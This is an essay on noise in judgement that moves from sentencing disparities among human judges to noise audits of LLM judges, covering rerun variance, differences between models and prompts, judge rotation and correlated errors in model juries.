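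$$\text{pattern noise}^2 = \text{stable pattern noise}^2 + \text{occasion noise}^2.$$

Stable pattern noise can occur without randomness. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* points out that two judges who each follow a fixed rule will produce noise if their rules differ.

If each judge gives only one verdict per case, an auditor can't tell how much of A's deviation of −1 comes from habit and how much from mood. When A judges the same case a second time, A's habits are the same, so any difference between the two verdicts comes from the occasion. Over many such pairs, half the average squared difference estimates the variance of a single verdict around the judge's usual answer.

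Evidence from repeated judgements suggests that occasion noise can be large. Kahneman and colleagues cite a finding that when software developers estimated how long the same task would take on two separate days, their answers differed by 71% on average. When pathologists assessed the severity of the same biopsies twice, the correlation between their ratings was only 0.61. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, Andrzej Uhl and Justin Pickett looked for similar inconsistency in survey data from six Central European countries, and Uhl says that the same person can recommend completely different sentences a year apart. The respondents were members of the public, so the survey data are only indirect evidence about judges.

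People remember cases, which makes it hard to have the same person judge a case twice independently. One solution is to mix the repeats in with many other cases. *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) describes a study of university pay in which 42 staff members assigned salaries to 175 profiles, 25 of them repeats. Memory is much less of an obstacle when researchers apply the same decomposition to language models.

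Another approach is to fit an equation that predicts a judge's verdicts from the features of the cases. Doherty and two colleagues, who work in a tradition that calls this judgment analysis, treat the predictable part as the judge's policy and the remainder as inconsistency. In one of their examples, 16 insurance managers each rated 200 job applicants, and the correlation between a manager's ratings and the equation's predictions ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. Squaring these correlations shows that the equations accounted for 20% to 49% of the variance. The rest may not all be occasion noise, because a manager may consistently follow a rule that the equation fails to capture.

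Occasion noise can also be mistaken for level noise. A judge who is irritable for a whole afternoon may give longer sentences in every case, and an audit held that afternoon will include the effect in its estimate of level noise. Repeating a case reveals the effect only if the judge's mood has had time to change, so a gap of five minutes is too short.

### The 1981 study of federal judges

In 1973 Marvin Frankel, an American federal judge, published an attack on his colleagues' sentencing powers. He described two men without criminal records who had cashed counterfeit cheques for $58.40 and $35.20. One was sentenced to 15 years in prison and the other to 30 days. Such cases were alarming but inconclusive, because two defendants are never quite alike.

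Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, gave every judge the same cases. Interviewers visited 264 federal judges in late 1979, and the main analysis covers 208 of them. Each judge read 16 cards, each describing an imaginary offender who had committed bank robbery or fraud. Each card listed seven facts, such as the offender's age and criminal record, whether he had led the crime or followed others, and how much money was involved. The researchers balanced the combinations of facts so that they could estimate the effect of each one separately. The judges could combine prison, supervision and a fine in any way, and they stated any prison term as the time the offender should actually serve.

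The average sentence was seven years. Kahneman and colleagues, who reanalyse the study in their book, put system noise at 3.4 years and level noise, which comes from differences in judges' general harshness, at 2.4 years. Subtracting the squares (11.56 − 5.76) leaves 5.80 for pattern noise, which comes from judges' differences over particular cases. Pattern noise is therefore also about 2.4 years, and each kind accounts for about half of the variance. If sentences follow a bell curve, two judges chosen at random would differ by 3.8 years on average over the same offender.

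The original paper implies even more noise. Clancy and his co-authors attributed 45% of the variance in prison terms to the cases, 21% to the judges' general harshness and 34% to interactions, meaning the judges' differing reactions to particular cases. The comparison below divides their sums of squares by the 3,328 sentences.

| Noise, in years | Level | Pattern | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures from *Noise* | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
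| Implied by the 1981 table | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.3 |

Both rows satisfy the equation, apart from rounding. They could differ partly because the book gives the standard deviation for an average case. If this was calculated by averaging the standard deviations of the 16 cases, rather than their squares, the figure for system noise would be lower. In both rows, pattern noise is at least as large as level noise, so correcting for each judge's overall severity would leave at least half of the variance.

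Clancy and his team distinguished disagreement between judges from instability in one judge over time, and measured only the first. But because the same features recurred across cases, their data give some indication of how much of the pattern noise was stable. Sixteen cases allow 15 independent comparisons for each judge. If the pattern noise had been pure chance, any one comparison, such as robbery against fraud, would have accounted for about a fifteenth of its 34%, or 2.3% of the total variance. The comparison between robbery and fraud actually accounted for 11.7%, and the offender's record for 4.8%. The other four features in the table each accounted for between 1.0% and 2.3%, about what chance would produce. Judges therefore seem to have had stable differences over how serious fraud is compared with robbery, and smaller ones over how much a criminal record matters.

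### Do short case descriptions distort the result?

Judges learn much less from a card with seven facts than from a trial. Clancy and his colleagues acknowledged that judges might disagree less if they knew more, but cited earlier research in which people who made sentencing and parole decisions used no more than about five factors. They also compared their results with a study of real sentences and found that four features had nearly the same order of importance in both. This supports using the cards to study how judges respond on average, but it is weak evidence of how far individual judges differ from that average.

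Kahneman thought the 1981 study understated the noise in real courtrooms, which he wrote is "surely only worse". The book argues that extra information gives judges more to disagree about, and that deciding 16 similar cases in a row makes it unusually easy to be consistent. It also cites influences that an interview leaves out, including hunger, for which its evidence is the disputed Israeli parole study. "Surely" is too strong, because an extra fact may settle a doubtful case as easily as create a doubt. Real judges also hear from lawyers on both sides, and Simple Justice, a defence lawyer's blog, criticises the study for omitting the effect of this advocacy, which could make sentences more similar or less.

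A busy judge who skims a card and names the first number that comes to mind also adds to the spread, and an auditor will mistake this carelessness for disagreement. The Cambridge Institute of Criminology quotes Uhl as calling such answers "cheap talk", because they have no consequences for the judge or any defendant. In *Noise in judicial decision-making*, Uhl and Pickett (2026) add that earlier studies often used small samples of judges with very different backgrounds, which makes it hard to separate noise from systematic effects such as experience.

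Researchers got around these problems by using a Polish exam in which candidates for judicial posts all sentence the same defendant. The exam had the necessary features of a noise audit, although it was not designed as one. Each of the 232 candidates read the same court file of more than 100 pages, wrote a sentencing judgement and justified it at length. They had 390 minutes, did not know what the others had decided, and had good reason to concentrate because the result affected their careers.

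The sentences varied even in kind. Some 54% of the candidates chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. From these shares one can calculate how often two randomly chosen candidates would agree on the type of punishment:

$$0.54^2 + 0.30^2 + 0.09^2 + 0.05^2 \approx 0.39.$$

The candidates would disagree on the type of outcome about 61% of the time. Those who chose the same type often differed on the amount, with prison terms ranging from a few months to several years. For an identical theft, the researchers wrote, some candidates would end the proceedings or impose a fine worth six Big Macs, while others would order four months in prison or 300 hours of community service.

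This is good evidence that short descriptions and bored participants do not create all the noise in sentencing studies. It doesn't show how much noise they add, since nobody gave the same candidates a one-paragraph version of the file. The candidates were also at the start of their judicial careers and may not yet have learned the usual local sentence for a burglary, so they might disagree more than experienced judges do. Experience did not reduce noise in the two financial organisations, but this is weak evidence about courts. But a real court mixes newcomers with veterans, which could make it noisier than a group of candidates with similar training.

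Exam candidates may choose the punishment that is easiest to defend in writing, or the one they think examiners prefer. If many make the same guess, their answers will be closer together than their real opinions. The people who set the exam may also favour a file where the punishment is hard to decide, which would make the answers vary more. The analysis covers one file, so it measures system noise only for that file. It cannot show whether the candidate who chose prison is severe in general, is severe towards thieves in particular, or was harsher than usual that day.

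Actual cases can provide some of the missing evidence. When courts assign cases at random, differences between judges' averages reveal level noise. The book mentions a study of American asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Such data reveal much less about pattern noise, because only one judge decides each case. Appeal courts avoid this limitation when several judges vote on the same defendant's case. BI Norwegian Business School (2026) describes a study in which Henrik Sigstad used more than 2,900 such cases from five courts, including the US Supreme Court and the Norwegian Court of Appeals. But judges on a panel may discuss a case before they vote and persuade one another, in which case an auditor who treated their votes as independent would underestimate the noise.

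### When disagreement is reasonable

Two judges may give different sentences because one has made a mistake or because they hold different, defensible views about what prison is for, and the spread in sentences is the same in either case. Doherty and colleagues therefore object to the term "stable pattern noise" and prefer to speak of a judge's policy, which reflects goals, values, training and experience. They argue that differences in policy often come from "honest differences of opinion".

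Some evidence suggests that such policies are real and not just a convenient summary of scattered answers. In one study, 40 accounting students rated 160 imaginary job offers, and researchers calculated how much weight each student gave to 19 features, such as pay. Eleven students later tried to pick out their own set of weights from all 40, and seven succeeded. If all eleven had been guessing, the chance of at least seven succeeding would have been about two in a billion.

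The 1981 study also contains signs of principled disagreement. Clancy and colleagues asked judges what they had hoped to achieve with some of their sentences. A majority named the same goal in only three of the 16 cases. Judges who wanted to keep an offender off the streets tended to choose longer terms than those who wanted to rehabilitate him. However, the researchers used a lenient significance test and asked about goals only after sentencing. In a subsample of 116 judges, political ideology, region and views about punishment accounted for about 40% of the variation in average sentences.

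The usual reply is that luck determines which of these philosophies an offender gets. A legislature could decide whether rehabilitation should come first. Assigning a case to whichever judge is free doesn't settle that question, and it treats two people differently for a reason that has nothing to do with them, so the system as a whole can be arbitrary even if each judge is reasonable.

I find nothing in this reply that makes either judge's sentence an error, and Kahneman and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

 

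The book applies its error equation only to judgements that aim at a true value, such as forecasts. Noise in an insurer's estimates makes them inaccurate and loses the insurer money. Sentencing has no agreed true value, so the objection to noise in courts is that similar cases get different sentences, and this objection depends on the view that like cases deserve like treatment.

Occasion noise is harder to defend on these grounds, because a difference in sentencing that depends on the day does not reflect a judge's principles. That is a practical reason to separate the two parts of pattern noise. Stable differences call for a policy decision by someone with the authority to make it, and an audit can reveal the disagreement. Doherty and his co-authors describe how the US agency for trucking safety noticed that identical violations drew different fines in different regions. At meetings that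 began in 2005, its investigators independently set fines for the same cases, much as in a noise audit, and facilitators trained in judgment analysis helped the agency address the differences.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

A noise audit cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Adding three years to every sentence in the table of judges A, B and C would leave system, level and pattern noise unchanged. The book treats the average sentence in each case as if it were just, but acknowledges that this assumption is false in reality, so a judge who departs from the average may be correcting an injustice.

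Reducing noise can make shared error easier to see. The book gives the example of sales forecasts with a bias of 10 percentage points and noise of the same size, of which 84% are too high. Halving the noise raises that share to 98%. The forecasts are still better by the usual measure, mean squared error, which falls from $10^2 + 10^2 = 200$ to $10^2 + 5^2 = 125$. Agreement among the human raters used to validate LLM judges can hide a shared error.

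American sentencing reform shows that reducing noise can leave shared error in place. In 1984, Congress responded to the evidence of disparity by creating a commission to write binding guidelines. The commission based them largely on average sentences in 10,000 past cases, because its members could not agree on what each crime deserved. According to one study the book cites, the expected difference between two judges fell from 17% of the sentence in 1986 and 1987 to 11% between 1988 and 1993. But the averages could include any excessive severity that earlier judges shared, and many judges did think some of the new sentences were too harsh. Simple Justice adds that this kind of consistency reduces individual assessment.

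The sentencing guidelines may still have restrained some biases. After the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005, the extra time a defendant could expect from a relatively harsh judge doubled from 2.8 months, and the gap between the sentences of Black and white defendants convicted of the same crimes widened. A noise audit could have detected the growing difference between judges. It would have missed the racial gap if every judge had seen the same defendants, because finding that gap requires counterfactual pairs, which are cases that differ only in the defendant's race.

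## Noise audits of language models

An auditor can run a noise audit on LLM judges in much the same way as on people. Repeating the identical request in a fresh conversation is like asking one person to judge a case again on another day, so the spread among these reruns measures occasion noise. Giving the case to a different model is like giving it to a different person. Some models score more generously overall than others, which produces level noise, and models also favour different answers, which produces stable pattern noise. A new model version or a new wording of the instructions can produce both kinds of noise, so an auditor should treat each combination of model, version and prompt as a separate judge.

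Reruns of one model cannot replace a group of judges. Running a model fifty times is more like asking one underwriter on fifty days than asking fifty underwriters with different habits. If the model tends to misread a question, most of its reruns will misread it too, so their agreement shows only that the model is consistent.

A difference between two models also has a different meaning from a difference between two people. The insurance company's clients got whichever underwriter was free, so their premiums depended partly on chance. A company that sends every case to one model doesn't have this source of chance. An auditor who substitutes another model learns how much the results depend on which model the company chose, a choice it made once, perhaps because of price.

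Lowering a model's temperature can reduce its occasion noise, which is impossible with people. But this can hide a close call without resolving it. A model that gives "A" a probability of 55% and "B" a probability of 45% will write "A" nearly every time at temperature 0, and the identical verdicts don't show how close the choice was.

### Repeating the identical request

Yagubyan's June 2026 experiment with two OpenAI judges shows how unevenly occasion noise can be distributed. Its 29 questions came from ten categories, such as coding, ethics and role play, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each answered every question once. Each judge compared every pair of answers 50 times and scored every answer 50 times from 1 to 10, which took 8,700 requests in total.

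On average, about 14% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict on the same question, but few questions were close to that average. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and on about a third of questions a judge never changed its verdict. For each judge, eight questions exceeded 20%. The highest share was 56%, which could exceed half only because the judges could also declare a tie. Verdicts tended to be unstable on questions about coding, writing and reasoning and stable on questions of knowledge, though each category had at most four questions.

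Unlike these comparisons, the separate scores can't reflect the order of the answers, since the judge saw only one at a time. Yagubyan summarised them with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in single scores that comes from stable differences between the answers:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}.$$

An intraclass correlation (ICC) of 1 means that each answer gets the same score every time, and an ICC of 0 means that scores differ only by chance. The ICC was 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini, so noise made up about 43% and 23% of the variance, respectively. When Yagubyan pooled the judges, 44.7% of the variance lay within questions. This is more than the noise share of either judge, so the pooled figure probably includes stable differences between the judges or between a question's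 two answers.

The ICC depends on how much the answers differ in quality as well as on how noisy the judge is. The variance within questions was 0.359 (a standard deviation of 0.6 points), and the variance between questions was about 0.44. If the answers had ranged from terrible to excellent, with a standard deviation of two points, the same noise would have given an ICC of $4/(4 + 0.359)$, or 0.92. Yagubyan deliberately chose similar answers. The low figures show that one score can't separate answers that similar, but an equally noisy judge could still tell good answers from bad ones.

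Yagubyan then estimated how many reruns a majority vote needs. For each number $K$, a simulation repeatedly drew $K$ of the recorded verdicts at random and checked whether their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched 86.6% of the time. The majority of three verdicts matched about 90% of the time, and the majority of 11 matched 95% of the time.

These figures are averages over very different questions. If 14% of the verdicts on every question were in the minority, three runs would match the usual verdict about 95% of the time, by the binomial formula $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$ with $p = 0.86$. Eleven runs were necessary because the disagreement was concentrated in about half of the questions. Three runs were enough for 95% on the 14 stable questions, but even 50 were too few on the other 15. For example, if a question had a 45% minority, the majority of 11 runs would match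 the more common verdict only 63% of the time. It therefore makes sense to run every question a few times and use the remaining runs on those with divided verdicts, as Yagubyan recommends.

The majority answer from 50 runs is only an estimate of the answer the judge favours. If a judge gives one answer 52% of the time, about a third of sets of 50 runs will have a majority for the other. An auditor who finds such an even split would do better to report it than to keep adding runs until one answer leads.

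Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, tested whether more consistent verdicts are also more accurate. They ran three open models three times on identical requests and measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance is important when one verdict is much more common than the other, because two judges that each pick at random, but choose the same label 95% of the time, will agree on 90.5% of cases.

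| Judge | Alpha, checking summaries | Alpha, comparing conversations | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy of majority of three | Accuracy without sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The accuracy figures are for the first task, in which the judge decided whether a summary was consistent with an article. They weight consistent and inconsistent summaries equally. Turning off sampling made the verdicts repeatable but left them about as accurate as in a typical single run. Taking a majority vote raised accuracy by one to three percentage points. In the second task, even the steadiest judge gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

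Consistency also varied with the criterion. When the models rated summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek and Qwen were fairly consistent on coherence and factual accuracy, but all three judges were inconsistent on fluency. If nearly all the summaries were fluent, they would have differed little on that criterion, and alpha would be low for the same reason that Yagubyan's ICCs were.

### Comparing reruns with changes of model

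Rerunning a single judge does not show how much a verdict depends on the choice of judge. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) measured variation both across reruns and across judges in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector. They had GPT-4o Mini score 200 samples for each task ten times at temperature 0, and had GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3 score the same set of samples for each metric. The standard deviation of a sample's scores averaged between 0.043 and 0.054 across reruns, depending on the metric, and between 0.100 and 0.221 across judges. The researchers describe the between-judge "variance" as two to four times larger, but this is the ratio of the standard deviations. The variance ratio is about 5 for the metric on which the judges disagreed least and about 17 for the one on which they disagreed most.

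Some of this was level noise. When the judges scored whether a source supported an answer, Mistral's average was 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini's was 0.823. Differences in harshness alone would have left the rankings of the samples the same, but the average correlation between the judges' rankings was only 0.43 to 0.68. The researchers read some of the disputed cases and found that GPT-4o Mini rejected answers unless the source explicitly stated a causal link, while Llama accepted a reasonable inference. This resembles a difference in policy between two human judges, and rerunning either model would not remove it.

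Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, separated level noise from pattern noise on a larger scale. In November 2025, they selected seven inexpensive models from different developers. The models scored managers' answers to analysts in 1,946 earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk, at temperature 0. On average, differences between the texts accounted for 34.4% of the variance, differences in how high the models scored overall (level noise) for 33.4%, and the models' differing reactions to particular texts (pattern noise) for 32.2%. The last share also includes any rerun noise, because each model scored each text only once.

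The averages conceal large differences between measures. The texts accounted for 74% of the variance in sentiment but only 13% for integrity, one of the measures of corporate culture. They accounted for 4% of the "specificity ratio", for which the model had to count specific items such as names and dates and divide by the number of words. This explicit rule did little to produce agreement, partly because the models couldn't count accurately. The median count of specific items ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's, and the models' word counts ranged from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice it. When the researchers substituted the true word counts, the average correlation between the models' rankings rose from 0.23 to 0.47.

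In other cases the models cited the same evidence but classified it differently. During one call, managers of the retailer Best Buy discussed tariffs. OpenAI's model cited this discussion and scored political risk at 0.75. Alibaba's Qwen also mentioned tariffs but gave a score of zero. The models' stated confidence did not help identify such cases, since the rankings of two models agreed slightly less when both were relatively confident.

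### Why a small source of noise can dominate an average

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, also measured how much a tested model's own answers vary. Five models, ranging from the small Qwen 2.5 7B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 80 questions from MT-Bench, a test of conversation, ten times each. The same five models then scored every answer from 1 to 10. For each model that gave answers, the researchers wrote a score as

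$$X_{ij\ell} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_{ij} + \gamma_\ell + \varepsilon_{ij\ell},$$

where $\mu$ is the panel's average score for the model, $\alpha_i$ is the effect of question $i$, $\beta_{ij}$ is the effect of answer $j$ to that question, $\gamma_\ell$ is the general generosity of judge $\ell$, and $\varepsilon_{ij\ell}$ is the residual, or whatever remains. For GPT-5.2's answers, the variances were as follows.

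| Source | Variance of one score | Variance of an average over 80 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.634 (39%) | 0.008 (2%) |
| Answer | 0.076 (5%) | 0.001 (under 1%) |
| Judge | 0.339 (21%) | 0.339 (96%) |
| Residual | 0.564 (35%) | 0.007 (2%) |

The right-hand column assumes that each question has one answer and that one randomly chosen judge scores them all. Averaging over 80 questions divides most of the variances by 80, but the variance from the judge's generosity does not shrink, because generosity affects every score equally. This is why Zhu and colleagues report that judges account for more than 94% of the variance of a benchmark average, although judges account for only about a fifth of the variance in the single scores above.

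The residual combines several effects. A judge may be strict about reasoning questions and lenient about creative ones, may mark a particular answer down for something in it, or may give a different score when run again. Each judge scored each answer only once, so the data can't separate these effects, just as the 1981 study of federal judges couldn't fully separate habit from mood. If the residual is counted as pattern noise, level noise made up 31% to 40% of the variance among judges on MT-Bench, close to the 38% implied by the 1981 table, and 39% to 80% on MindEval, a test of mental health support.

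A model's leniency can change from task to task. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval, so a leniency correction estimated on one task may make scores less accurate on another.

A judge that is equally harsh towards every model does not affect their ranking. But the judges on MT-Bench were harsher towards some models than others, and three different models came first depending on the judge. The top three models were also close, with panel averages of 8.75, 8.72 and 8.61.

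### The wording of the prompt

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) varied the wording of the instructions as well as the judge. Three models rated whether 141 responses to hazardous prompts were safe, using five wordings and eight reruns. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating. Judges' differing reactions to particular responses added 16.7%, and their differing reactions to particular wordings added 12.4%. The average effect of wording and the effect of reruns each contributed less than 0.5%.

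A change in wording can affect individual judges even when its average effect across a panel is small. If it makes one judge stricter and another more lenient, the changes cancel in the average, but they still affect anyone who uses only one of those judges. In a smaller test, Yagubyan gave two judges a second version of the prompt for ten questions, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Some of those changes may be due to chance, because each version had only 20 runs and Yagubyan did not compare them with a second set of runs using the original prompt. The second version also added step-by-step instructions, so it changed more than the wording.

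The measured effect of wording depends on which prompt changes count as rewordings. Messing also analysed a multiple-choice test, which needs no judge, and found that accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses ran too long and were cut off. Messing excluded it because counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. An auditor should keep the required answer format and level of reasoning the same when comparing wordings, or the result may reflect answers that were cut off.

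Ignoring how results vary between judges and prompts makes them look more certain than they are. Messing simulated surveys of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, and treated the average over three judges and five prompts as the target. With one judge and one prompt, a nominal 95% confidence interval contained the target reasonably often when the sample had 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time when it had 2,000. The larger sample narrowed the interval around the average for that judge and prompt, which differed from the target.

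### When the tested model varies more than the judge

*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) seems to point the other way. The researchers collected three sets of answers from each of three AI systems to 120 questions about office documents. A panel of GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded each set three times by majority vote. A system's overall score had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.45 percentage points across sets of answers, but only 0.15 to 0.18 points across gradings of the same answers. The researchers concluded that collecting more answers was a better use of money than grading the same ones again.

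This is compatible with the finding that judges dominate. Shaik and colleagues used the same panel throughout, so their measure of judge noise could not include differences between judges. Their judges also had an unusually narrow task, which was to decide whether an answer stated each of the 5,414 short claims into which experts had broken the ideal answers. Even so, when the researchers removed one member of the panel, the other two reached the full panel's verdict on only 78% to 89% of the claims, which suggests that a different panel could have produced noticeably different scores.

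The audits' results also differ because of the temperature and the unit of analysis. Yagubyan's main experiment used a temperature of 1 and looked at single verdicts on closely matched answers, which makes rerun noise easy to see. Messing looked at an average over many items, where most of that noise cancels out. The percentages therefore can't be carried over from one task to another, and an auditor needs a small pilot with the actual judges and cases. In Messing's pilot for the safety ratings, the estimates were that three judges and three wordings without reruns would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of a single judge and prompt. The full design, with eight reruns and five wordings, would cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost of a single judge and prompt.

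### Rotating the judges

Having every judge score every answer is expensive. Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges instead, a method they call CyclicJudge. The first judge scores the first answer, the second judge scores the next one, and so on, returning to the first after a full round. Suppose a benchmark has $n$ questions, $K$ judges and a budget of $B$ scores per question. Apart from the variance due to the choice of questions, the variance of the benchmark average is

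$$\frac{K\sigma^2_\beta + \sigma^2_\varepsilon}{nB} \text{ (all judges)}, \quad \frac{\sigma^2_\beta + \sigma^2_\gamma + \sigma^2_\varepsilon}{nB} \text{ (random judge)}, \quad \frac{\sigma^2_\beta + \sigma^2_\varepsilon}{nB} \text{ (rotation)}.$$

With five judges and the variances for GPT-5.2's answers, the numerators are 0.944, 0.979 and 0.640. Rotation reduces this variance by about a third compared with either alternative. It uses each judge equally often, so their differences in generosity cancel, and it spreads the scores over more answers, so any single answer has less influence.

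Zhu and colleagues also measured how often each method ranked a different model first than the full panel did. With five scores per question on MT-Bench, this happened 51% of the time with a single judge, 33% with random judges, 27% with all judges on each answer and 20% with rotation. With 50 scores per question, the rate fell to 0.2% for rotation but stayed at about 50% for a single judge.

The method cancels each judge's average generosity but not its harshness on particular questions. The organiser also has to shuffle the questions so that one judge doesn't get all the coding tasks. Because the method treats the panel's average as correct, it can't remove a bias that all the judges share. It also suits benchmarks better than exams. If a school rotated judges among its pupils' essays, the class average would be fair, but each pupil's mark would depend on which judge happened to get the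 essay, the same problem that the insurance company's clients faced.

### Replacing a judge with a newer one

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang tested in July 2026 whether upgrading a judge improves its verdicts. They used four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. They compared each model with the next in its series on datasets with human verdicts.

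Accuracy clearly improved only between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next one, which has 4 billion parameters. It rose from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, and by less on comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Only these two of the 18 results remained significant after the researchers corrected for running multiple tests. On a third dataset, the largest Qwen3 model was slightly less accurate than the smallest, at 76.9% against 77.9%. Consecutive MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points.

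These tests measure net improvement, so they would miss some kinds of instability. If a new version corrects 30 wrong verdicts and gets 30 previously correct ones wrong, its accuracy is unchanged, even though 60 people or products have received a different result. To measure the noise an upgrade introduces, an auditor has to count the changed verdicts and compare that number with how many change between two runs of the old version.

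### Why larger juries add little

The case for combining verdicts goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as a jury grows, if the jurors vote independently and each is right more than half the time. The majority of five independent judges who are each right 68% of the time would be right about 81% of the time.

Yang and colleagues formed juries from repeated runs of one model at a temperature of 0.7. Errors on LLMBar had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 between runs of the same Qwen3 model and 0.66 to 0.71 between MiniMax runs. For the smallest Qwen3 model, accuracy was 46.3% with one run, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

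The runs do not influence one another, but their errors are correlated because they share a tendency on each question. With a correlation near 1, the model is almost always right on some questions and almost always wrong on others, so voting changes little. Where its verdicts are divided, voting helps if the right answer is slightly more common and hurts if the wrong one is. Yang and colleagues modeled this by letting the probability of a correct vote vary between questions according to a beta distribution. With an average accuracy of 68% and a correlation of 0.95, their formula predicts that a jury of five will also be right about 68% of the time. Across the juries they tested, the formula's predictions were within two percentage points of the observed accuracy.

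Juries of different models have more to offer, but less than their size suggests. If each vote has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two votes have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the average of $k$ votes has a variance of $\sigma^2[1 + (k-1)\bar\phi]/k$. Setting this equal to $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$, the variance of an average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent votes, gives the effective number of judges:

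$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391)$, or about 2.2, independent ones. At that correlation, even infinitely many judges would be equivalent to only $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

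The jury was right on 72.0% of the items, while independent judges of the same quality were predicted to reach about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but less than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Hard items explain some shared errors, but adjusting for how much people disagreed about each item closed only a small part of the gap. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings that most people did not share. In that case, the jury would be more accurate than it looks, but the judges would be no more independent.

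A jury mainly protects against having picked a poor judge. Kohli's jury barely beat the best single judge, at 71.8%, and on two other datasets it was worse than the best judge by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. But the nine judges averaged only about 67.5% accuracy, and an organisation without human verdicts to check against doesn't know which judge is best. In Messing's Chatbot Arena data, averaging scores over three judges and five prompts raised agreement with individual human voters to 72.5%, from 67.0% for a single judge.

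Research from September 2026 had similar results. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested juries that took the median verdict of several models, including higher-tier ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none clearly beat the best single judge on any dataset. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open models provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges, so even a unanimous vote of all ten counts as only three or four independent votes. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the models' shared errors.

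Shared errors can also make an average across models seem more reliable than it is. Boustanifar and Mansouri calculated that the average of their seven models would rank texts reliably on ten of the 13 measures, but would give reliable absolute scores on only five. Their formulas divide the disagreement between models by seven, which assumes that the models' errors are independent. If all seven models make the same error on a text, the formulas count it as a real feature of the text, so the 34.4% of variance attributed to texts may include some shared error.

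### Whether the verdict follows from the rubric

A judge can be consistent and still ignore its instructions. Feuer and colleagues devised a test for this that needs neither human verdicts nor a second judge. They asked four models to compare answers from Arena-Hard Auto on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and to give an overall verdict in the same response. They then used regression to predict the overall verdict $o_i$ from the five scores $f_{i1}, \dots, f_{i5}$:

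$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i.$$

The weights $\beta_j$ are the values that best fit the judge's verdicts, so the test does not assume how important style should be. A second version adds squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combines them nonlinearly. The better fit gives the share of the variance in verdicts that the rubric explains, which the researchers call schematic adherence.

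| Judge | Variance the rubric scores leave unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

Feuer and colleagues take these figures, from October 2025, as evidence that judges depart from their own rubric. Some of the unexplained variance could instead come from chance or from the instructions themselves. The prompt instructed the judge to consider how important each criterion was for the subject at hand, so a judge following it might give correctness more weight in a maths question and style more weight in a poem. A regression with one set of weights for all questions would treat this as a departure from the rubric. Fitting separate weights for each type of question would be a fairer test. Separate weights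 seem unlikely to explain most of the 87% to 91% unexplained for DeepSeek, but they could explain much of the 26% for GPT-4o-mini.

Even if the fit were good, the judge could have formed an overall preference first and then given the preferred answer high scores on every criterion, rather than basing its verdict on the criteria. There is some reason to suspect this, because the rankings on most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93, even though a concise answer is often less complete.

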